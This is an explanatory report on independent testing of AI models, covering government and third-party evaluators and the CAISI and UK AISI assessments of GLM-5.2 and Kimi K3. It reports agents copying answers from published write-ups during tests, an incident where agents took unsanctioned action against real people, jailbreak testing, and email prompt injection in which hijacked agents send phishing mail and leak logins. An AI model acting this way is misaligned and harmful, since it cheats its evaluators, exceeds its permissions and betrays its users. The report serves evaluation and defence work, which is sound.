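# Independent evaluation of AI models: government assessments, third-party leaderboards and how their results are used

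## Who tests AI models from outside the company, and what they publish

Independent evaluation of AI models means testing by an organization that did not develop the model. Government institutes, non-profit research groups and companies all do this. They share some results only with the developer or with officials, and publish others as reports or as rankings that buyers use to choose between models.

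Outside testing matters because developers grade their own models. A company that announces a new model usually publishes a table of scores with it, and the new model usually does well in that table. These scores are self-reported, meaning the company ran the tests and chose to publish the results. Even accurate scores may not be comparable, because a score depends on the testing method as well as the model.

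Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, has a suite of 96 cybersecurity tasks and scores a model by its average success rate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model always solves 60 of them, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 70. With five independent attempts, and a rule that one success is enough, the model fails each of those last 20 tasks only one time in 32, and its expected score rises to about 79. A developer who gave its own model five attempts and a rival one attempt could therefore report a nine-point lead between two identical models without misstating either score.

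A score is usable only if it comes with the test conditions. UK AISI's 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports allowing five attempts at each task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a cap on them is called a token budget. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act over many steps. A model that can only print an answer may fail to repair a faulty program, but succeed once a scaffold lets it open the files, run the program and try again. An outside evaluator can make scores much easier to compare by running every model with the same scaffold and token budget, though a scaffold may still suit one model better than another.

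Public test questions can end up in the text that developers use for training, a problem known as contamination. Even under fair test conditions, a model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. A held-out benchmark guards against this because the evaluator keeps the tasks private. The US standards agency NIST opened a programme of this sort in August 2026, beginning with image analysis. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a closed testing environment with datasets that developers have not seen. However, readers cannot inspect private tasks either, so they have to trust the evaluator that the questions are sound.

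How a developer distributes a model also affects what outsiders can test. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, so evaluators can test it without asking permission. They can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, only through services that its developer controls, so they either buy the same access as any customer or ask the developer for better access, such as to an early version.

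### The evaluators

The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department. Its official name has been the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* since autumn 2026, but most of its published work carries the older name. Its mandate, set out on the NIST page titled with the new name, focuses on capabilities that could threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the stated examples. CAISI also assesses the capabilities of models from "adversary" countries and checks them for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The mandate doesn't cover bias or how well a model serves ordinary users. It does give CAISI the promotional task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology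 by foreign governments, which is relevant when reading its comparisons of American and Chinese models.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at NIST after a 2023 executive order. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, CAISI, on 3 June 2025, as reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which set out the new mandate, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. CAISI renegotiated the earlier testing agreements and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing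 the total to five developers, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on 5 May 2026. All of the agreements are voluntary, and in June the White House was still urging Meta to sign one, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The latest name followed a presidential order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The order probably prompted the change, since the centre's current mandate repeats the 2025 text almost word for word with "SI" in place of "AI".

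UK AISI does similar work with more money. It tests frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of the time, for dangerous skills, and has tracked their ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. It also attacks their safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation of $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which also counts a federal loan to CAISI, puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's and the British staff at more than three times the size.

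Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, inside a public agency that promotes information technology. The institute has focused more on evaluation methods than on judging particular models, and has published guides to safety evaluation and to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. CAISI also publishes guidance, including a November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, which is how much access to a model improves a person's performance at a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

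Three non-profit groups produce many of the public measurements of general ability:

- METR tests how well models work on their own as agents. Its best-known measure is the length of task a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR also reviews developers' arguments that their models are safe.
- Epoch AI studies trends in AI. It runs benchmarks, among them a set of very hard mathematics problems, and merges results from many benchmarks into a single index of capability.
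- The ARC Prize Foundation maintains puzzles that most people can solve but that models have found difficult. The solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples or, in a later version, from playing a game that comes without instructions. The foundation keeps some of the puzzles private.

The companies are a more mixed group:

- Artificial Analysis runs one set of benchmarks on a large number of models and combines the scores into an index. It also measures speed and price, which developers' announcements often leave vague.
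- Arena, which grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which is better. Its ranking therefore measures what users prefer, and correctness counts only as far as users notice it.
- Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI developers, runs leaderboards on difficult questions and tasks, many of them held-out.
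- Vals AI tests models on professional work, in fields such as law, finance and tax.
- Irregular is a security company. Developers engage it to find out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and most readers meet its findings in the developers' own documents.

Several of these companies sell services to the developers whose models they test, so "third-party" on a chart means only that someone other than the developer ran the test.

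### What reaches the public

Evaluators produce four kinds of output: private findings from pre-release testing, public assessments of released models, leaderboards, and reviews of a developer's safety claims. The public sees much more of some than of others.

In pre-deployment testing, evaluators examine a model before its public release and give their findings to the developer, who can still change it. They can test more deeply than a customer could. NIST explains that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can also measure capabilities the safeguards would normally block. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, before and after release, including some on models the public had never seen. Very little of this work is published. Exceptions include a joint pre-deployment test by the American and British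 institutes, which NIST lists among its publications and which dates from when both still had "safety" in their names. The terms of the testing can also be secret. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

The public learns about pre-deployment tests mostly through system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of the models they release. The developer writes the card and chooses which results to include. Transformer compared two sets of cards from 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, and found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI in both sets and none credited to CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's testing. CAISI may have found less, or it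 may have reported findings that the companies could not publish, since its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

A public assessment is a report on a model that has already been released. CAISI has published several on Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, although Transformer reports that the administration stopped the publication of such reports in June 2026. The choice of models partly reflects CAISI's mandate, and open-weight models are also easier to assess because testing them requires no agreement with the developer. Public assessments are often the most useful documents for judging a comparison, because good ones include the test conditions and the assessment's own weak points. UK AISI, comparing open-weight with closed models, warns that its set-up probably underestimates the open-weight ones slightly and that its results support no conclusions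 beyond cybersecurity. Assessments can become outdated quickly, because each describes one model at one date and a stronger model may be released within weeks.

A leaderboard is a standing table of scores to which the evaluator adds models as they appear. Anyone can read the ranking, usually free of charge, but the underlying material is often less accessible because evaluators may withhold the tasks and publish only the scores. An evaluator may also replace tasks or change how it combines them, which can change a model's score even though the model has not changed. A leaderboard score is therefore hard to use without a date and a version, and scores from different versions of the same table may not be comparable.

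In a review of safety claims, the evaluator examines the developer's written case that a model is safe enough to use or release. It asks for more evidence where the case is thin and judges whether the conclusion follows, but may run few or no tests itself. METR did this in 2025 for a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage work, and published its opinion. Publication depends on both sides agreeing, and the reviewer may have to leave out reasons that rely on confidential material. Broadly similar reviews may soon be more common. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December that AI labs had agreed to take on external safety auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor who reports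 to a company's board can change what the company does even if the audit is never published.

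## How the US centre tests an open-weight model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), describes the set-up in enough detail for someone with suitable hardware to repeat much of the work, because the model's weights (its parameters) and most of the benchmarks are public. The main exception is a private software benchmark, on which GLM-5.2 fell furthest behind the best American model.

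### Choosing the benchmarks

An evaluator could make a model look far behind, without misreporting any score, by running thirty benchmarks and publishing only the nine with the widest gaps. Fixing the list before seeing any results guards against this. CAISI (2026) stated that it had done so when it evaluated another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the spring. The model looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but performed more like the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's list.

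Readers have to take the commitment on trust, because neither report includes a dated copy of the list, and CAISI did not repeat the statement in July. Both reports use nine benchmarks, but between May and July CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of abstract reasoning, and added ExploitBench, a test of building cyberattacks. CAISI gave no reason for the change. There may be a good one, but anyone auditing the procedure would want to see it, along with a list published before testing began.

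### Setting up the model

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using a paid service from Z.ai or another company. A downloaded copy stays the same throughout the test and anyone else can fetch the same files, whereas a commercial service may add filters or change its settings without notice. CAISI warns that testing through such a service could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Running models of this size takes a lot of hardware. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes a NIST notice seeking contractors to host open-weight models for CAISI.

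CAISI also has to choose the numerical precision, which is how many bits of memory store each of the model's parameters. It ran GLM-5.2 in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per parameter instead of the original 16. This halves the memory needed but rounds the parameters more coarsely, which can make a model slightly worse. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. The scores therefore roughly describe the model customers get, and the 16-bit version might score a little better.

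CAISI followed the developer's recommendations for the remaining settings: how much text the model can take in and write, how much randomness goes into its choice of words, and how long it reasons before answering, which CAISI set to the maximum. CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics problems, without which scores were 5–10% lower. Following the developer's advice makes it hard for the developer to blame a poor score on the tester. It also means that the scores show how GLM-5.2 performs with maximum reasoning, so a user who shortens the reasoning to save money can expect weaker performance.

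A mistake in any of this can look like a lack of ability. If the tester sets the output limit too low, for example, the model runs out of space before it reaches an answer and the grader marks it wrong. CAISI therefore repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition), and reports that it reproduced both results. This is good evidence that the model was running properly and that FP8 did little harm. It is weaker evidence about the agent tasks, because both tests consist of short questions with short answers and would not reveal a fault in how the model's commands reach its tools. CAISI also does not print Z.ai's two scores next to its own or state how close a match it required.

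### Running agent tasks on a budget

For benchmarks that require many steps with tools, CAISI used the same scaffold for every model, the standard ReAct agent in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. In this scaffold, the model writes down what it will do next, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer or reaches its limit.

The limit is a budget of "weighted tokens", which CAISI calculates as follows:

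weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Unique input is new material, such as a file the model opens for the first time. Total input is much larger because the scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, and all of it counts again.

Suppose a model takes 100 steps, and at each one reads 3,000 tokens of new material and writes 1,000. The 100,000 tokens it writes count in full, and the 300,000 new tokens it reads count as 69,000. The model rereads the whole conversation at each step, and by the last step that is 399,000 tokens long. Its total input is therefore 20.1 million tokens, which count as 402,000. Altogether, the run uses 571,000 weighted tokens. That is within the one million that CAISI allows for its own software benchmark, PortBench, but over the 500,000 it allows for SWE-Bench Verified, a public one. A run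 of 50 such steps would use only 185,500, less than a third as many, because the amount of rereading grows much faster than the number of steps.

The token weights resemble commercial pricing. For GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI charges about 17% as much for new input as for output, and under 2% as much for input that its servers have recently processed, according to the prices CAISI listed in May. The budget is therefore a rough cap on computing cost and can't be compared directly with a cap on unweighted tokens, such as UK AISI's 2.5 million. It also puts models that reason at length at a disadvantage, since they reach the cap after fewer steps. CAISI does not report how many runs ended at the cap. On ExploitBench, each model gets 300 messages per task instead of a token budget.

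### Safeguards off for capability, on for security

Commercial models usually have safeguards at two levels. Model-level safeguards are refusals the model learned in training. System-level safeguards are separate programs, such as classifiers that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off. It switched them back on for its tests of security and safeguards, to match what the public gets. Mythos Preview was not part of those tests. GLM-5.2 ran without system-level safeguards in all tests, because someone who downloads the weights gets none. Model-level safeguards stayed active in every model.

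The switch is needed because a blocked task counts as a failure. If a classifier stopped Opus 4.8 halfway through an exploit, the score would treat the model as unable to build one, even if it could have finished without the classifier. GLM-5.2, which has no classifier to block it, would then look closer to the frontier than it is. A safeguards test measures what an ordinary user could get the product to do, so it has to be run with the classifiers on.

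The closed models' capability scores therefore come from versions that ordinary customers cannot use. A security professional using the public version of Opus 4.8 may be refused help with tasks that CAISI's version completed. The difference should be small in mathematics or everyday programming, where the classifiers have little to block. Mythos Preview was even further from an ordinary product. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company released it only to selected cyber defenders. For someone choosing a model in July 2026, the best PortBench score among publicly available models was therefore GPT-5.5's 78.0, while Mythos Preview's 80.1 mostly indicated where the frontier stood.

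### What the benchmarks measure

The nine benchmarks in CAISI's July report fall into four domains:

- **Mathematics.** SMT 2025, PUMaC 2024 and OTIS-AIME 2025 contain 58, 55 and 30 competition problems for strong high-school students. They show whether a model can get through a long calculation to a definite answer. They don't test whether it can write a proof or do research.
- **Science.** GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. FrontierScience, in the version CAISI used, has olympiad problems with short answers, which another model grades. Both test knowledge and reasoning on questions with known answers, which is only part of what a scientist does.
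- **Software engineering.** SWE-Bench Verified has 489 real problems from 12 public code repositories, and the model has to change the code so that it passes the relevant tests. This is close to routine maintenance work. PortBench asks for something bigger, the translation of a whole program into another language.
- **Cybersecurity.** ExploitBench and CTF-Archive measure skill at building attacks and solving security puzzles.

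Agents tested on public benchmarks may be able to find the answers online. In one case described in a CAISI blog post on cheating in agent evaluations, GPT-5 fetched a published write-up of a security challenge and submitted the answer it found there. CAISI identified three such cases for GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3 on Cybench, a set of 40 security tasks, and also found agents looking up code on SWE-Bench Verified. An evaluator can catch this by reading the record of what the agent did, or prevent it by cutting off internet access, but neither method protects against contamination.

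CAISI built PortBench to try to avoid both problems, and keeps it private. The model receives a working command-line tool, a program that the user operates by typing commands, and has to rebuild it in a different programming language. CAISI then runs hidden test cases on the new version and reports the percentage that pass. GLM-5.2 could therefore have scored 41.7 by producing many programs that half worked, without completing 41.7% of the translations.

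CAISI has published little about how the hidden tests work, but *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a public benchmark for similar work, gives an idea. It runs the same tests on the original program and the translation, and checks only inputs and outputs. If the program counts the words in a file, both versions should print the same number for the same file, whatever language they are written in. The tests have to be hidden because an agent that can see them may write code that passes them and does little else.

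In May CAISI promised a fuller description of PortBench, but its July report covers the benchmark in two sentences, without giving the number of tasks, the languages or any sample. The scores are averages of a "maximum", which CAISI doesn't define but is probably the best of several attempts. Judging by the published error, the score rests on no more than about 120 independent results. PortBench may well be a good test, but readers cannot check this, as with any private benchmark.

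### The results for GLM-5.2

The table shows CAISI's scores outside cybersecurity, as percentages with standard errors.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
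| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

A standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if the evaluator repeated the test with other tasks of the same kind. When each task is either passed or failed, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share passed and n the number of tasks. GLM-5.2 passed 39.3% of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive, so the formula gives 2.9 points, the figure CAISI reports. The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap smaller than about twice that error could easily be chance. This method is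 slightly too cautious when both models did the same tasks, as they did here, but readers would need the task-by-task results to correct for that.

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 38.4 points with a combined error of 5.1, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. On GPQA-Diamond, it trails GPT-5.5 by 4.1 points with a combined error of 2.5, a gap that could be due to chance. It scores above Mythos Preview on SMT 2025, but by less than the combined error. The mathematics comparison may also slightly favour GLM-5.2, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro probably ran without the prompt that Z.ai recommends. Their scores match those that CAISI published in May, before GLM-5.2 existed.

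The same arithmetic supports the hedge in the report's headline claim that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Chance could explain each of its leads over DeepSeek V4 Pro in the table, and it scored slightly lower on PortBench and PUMaC. The case for ranking it first rests mostly on cybersecurity, where CAISI had only an estimated score for DeepSeek on one benchmark and no score on the other.

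Benchmarks stop being informative when every good model gets nearly everything right. A model that misses 2% of the questions makes half as many mistakes as one that misses 4%. That may be a real difference in ability, but the scores are only two points apart and their statistical errors are about as large. GLM-5.2's 98.6 on OTIS-AIME would fit 207 correct answers out of 210, or seven attempts at each of the 30 problems. GPT-5.5 got everything right, so three answers would make up the whole difference. The formula gives an error of 0.0 for any perfect score, so GPT-5.5's 0.0 doesn't mean its result is certain. With so few wrong answers, a badly worded question or a mistake in the answer key can affect the comparison as much as the models' abilities do.

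Scores on OTIS-AIME converged quickly. In a table that CAISI published in December 2025, seven models ranged from 58.3 to 91.9, while the five in the July table are within three points of each other. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2025 problems as "legacy" evaluations. Such tests can still reveal a faulty set-up, and their old scores help connect new models with earlier ones when CAISI combines its results into a single estimate. That estimate puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

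Models have not yet reached the top of PortBench's scale. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's PortBench results put it well below the older Opus 4.6, which had scored 60 in May. Contamination is one possible reason for the discrepancy. GLM-5.2 is only six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems and solutions are public, but 36 points behind on PortBench.

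But the two benchmarks also involve different work. Fixing one fault in an existing program is a smaller job than rebuilding a program from scratch, and GLM-5.2 may simply be worse at the bigger job. The ranking of the American models also changes between the benchmarks, with Opus 4.8 scoring six points above GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 17 points below it on PortBench. To isolate contamination, an evaluator would need public and private tasks of the same kind, which CAISI's suite lacks. Still, the result shows that a good score on public bug-fixing problems is a poor guide to how a model handles a whole program.

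### CAISI's published assessments

CAISI has published six assessments like this one since September 2025, all of them on Chinese models. In the press release for the first, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST traces the work to the White House's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The assessments include American models only for comparison, and there is no equivalent report on the weaknesses of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. CAISI produced the fifth assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), jointly with UK AISI.

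| Published | Model | Headline finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption (NIST) |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones (CAISI) |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the frontier (CAISI) |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (CAISI) |
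| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (cybersecurity only) | Well below the leading models, but above GLM-5.2 (UK AISI and CAISI) |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (cybersecurity) | Most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano and colleagues) |

Transformer reported that the administration halted these publications in June. If so, the halt was brief, since three of the six appeared later. The GLM-5.3 assessment was still the latest on NIST's list in early December.

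The reports differ in how much testing they are based on. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 findings a week after the model's release, before its weights were due to be available, and the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, so they give it a wider margin of error. They also report an ExploitBench score of 24% for GLM-5.2, without explaining why CAISI's own report gave 21.4 ± 0.9 six days earlier. The difference of about three points hardly matters for the conclusion about Kimi K3, which scored 32%, but it would matter to someone comparing one model's score from the first report with a rival's from the second. It is therefore safer to compare models within a single report.

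## Testing dangerous skills, safeguards and security

Evaluators can test whether a model is able to carry out a cyberattack, whether it will do so for anyone who asks, and whether a stranger can take it over and turn it against the person using it. Headlines often reduce these findings to one word, such as "unsafe", though a model can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a weak model that never refuses is easy to misuse but cannot do much damage, while a strong model that refuses every harmful request may still obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email.

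Each question needs its own measure.

| Question | Test | Measure | Closed models' system-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Building exploits, attacking a simulated network | Share of milestones or number of steps reached | Off |
| What will it agree to do? | Harmful requests, with and without tricks to get past refusals | Share of requests answered, and detail in the answers | On |
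| Can an outsider turn it against its user? | Malicious instructions placed in emails or documents | Share of cases in which the model carries them out | On |

None of these measures shows how much a model helps an unskilled person do something harmful. That takes a study with human participants.

### What a model can do

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI tested its cyber skills in two ways. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. CAISI explained in its GLM-5.2 report that the model earns credit for milestones, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the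 share of milestones it reaches.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the top milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. Its score therefore doesn't mean that it builds a working exploit a third of the time. The most capable models reached the top milestone on 20 tasks on average. The benchmark also gives the model a known flaw and the patch that repairs it, so a high score doesn't show that a model can find new flaws.

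Even within cybersecurity, a model's performance on one skill only partly predicts its performance on another. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57.2 to 40.7. On CTF-Archive, a set of security puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 and Mythos Preview 65.6, a gap that could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 on ExploitBench, close to GPT-5.5, but was 22 points behind it on CTF-Archive.

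A real attack also takes many steps, and a model that can do each of them separately may still lose its way. UK AISI therefore supplements its narrow tasks with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The Kimi K3 assessment used a range called The Last Ones, an imitation corporate network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, UK AISI and CAISI recorded these averages:

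| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged only about 15 steps. TechInformed points out that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 is therefore probably less than half the work, and the step counts understate how far Kimi K3 is behind the American models.

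The number of completed attacks is easier to interpret, but ten attempts are too few to measure it precisely. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Results also depend on the exact version of a model. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three. It warned that later versions of the same model can change the institute's estimate of what frontier models can do.

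UK AISI and CAISI list several ways the range is easier than a real target. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The network has no defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure that a route to the goal exists. The evaluators therefore limit their conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". However, the model works alone in this test, and it might get further if a skilled person helped it whenever it got stuck.

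As in the GLM-5.2 tests, the closed American models ran without their system-level safeguards, so the step counts don't measure how much each product would help a criminal. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, while the public versions of the American models might block much of the work. Kimi K3 could therefore be closer to the American models in usefulness to a criminal than it was in these tests, or even ahead of them.

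Removing safeguards can make the testing itself risky. UK AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that, in a July 2026 cyber test, agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### What a model will agree to do

To test refusals, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It then repeated the requests with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's refusals. For each model, it chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Other models graded whether the answers fully complied and how much relevant detail they contained. The second measure is needed because a jailbreak may produce an answer too vague to be useful.

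GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, each allowing up to 300 messages, it never refused, probably because the tasks contain no openly malicious wording. Defenders also build exploits, for example to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. Still, the first result alone makes GLM-5.2 look much harder to misuse for cyberattacks than it is, because an attacker can leave out the malicious purpose.

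In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. The test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that gives a long, wrong answer therefore looks worse than one that refuses, even though the answer may be of little use to an attacker.

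The gap was much wider in the assessment of DeepSeek's models that NIST published in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

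These figures come from tests that used a jailbreak, so they don't show how often R1-0528 would answer a plain request. They also can't be compared directly with the GLM-5.2 results, because the later test selected jailbreaks separately for each model. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks, which is a good reason not to apply the DeepSeek result to Chinese models in general.

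### Why open weights give only a lower bound

CAISI describes its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on misuse, because someone who downloads a model can use the same prompts as the evaluator and can also modify the model so that it stops refusing. If prompting alone gets a model to answer 20% of harmful requests, this person could get at least 20% answered, and possibly close to 100%.

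The developer of a closed model can still close an account or add a new filter when it discovers a weakness after release. Z.ai can do the same for customers of its own service, but it cannot recall or repair copies of GLM-5.2 that other people have already downloaded.

A good refusal score on an open-weight model is still useful, since many users will never modify the model. But it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker with some technical skill could do with the model. Capability tests are a better guide to that, because they show what the model could do if it never refused.

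### Whether an outsider can turn the model against its user

An office assistant built on a language model may read emails, open documents and send messages for its user. An attacker can try to hijack it by sending an email that contains instructions for the model. If the assistant treats those instructions as its user's, it may forward private files or send the attacker a password. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim and has asked for nothing harmful.

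CAISI measures this with HijackEval, a private benchmark that places the model in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain an attack. The attack success rate is the percentage of cases in which the model carries out the attacker's task. CAISI used four attacker tasks and 31 publicly available attacks, and reported the result for the most effective attack on each model.

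Choosing the most effective attack is realistic, since a real attacker would do the same, but it can exaggerate the result. Suppose each of the 31 attacks works 10% of the time and the evaluator tries each one 20 times. By luck alone, the best of them will probably succeed at least five times, an apparent success rate of 25% or more. CAISI avoids this by using one set of cases to choose the attacks and another to measure how often they work.

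None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. But developers can train their models to resist public attacks, so CAISI ran a second test in which an automated system kept searching for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The second test is probably more informative, although it covers only one attacker task and one way of delivering the attack. The closed models also had their system-level safeguards on, so part of their lead may come from the filters around them.

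In the 2025 assessment, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. NIST's announcement gives the ratio but not the two rates behind it, which could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%. The difference matters to a company choosing a model, because in the second case even the American models would obey one malicious email in 20, which may already make them too risky to connect to a mailbox.

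Unlike refusal results, hijacking results for open-weight models are not a lower bound. The company that runs the model is the likely victim of a hijacking, so it has no reason to remove the model's resistance. It can also add protections that CAISI's set-up left out, such as filters or requiring a person to approve every outgoing message.

### The censorship measure

The DeepSeek assessment also measured political censorship, which falls outside the three questions about danger because it concerns the answers a model gives in ordinary use. NIST reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models.

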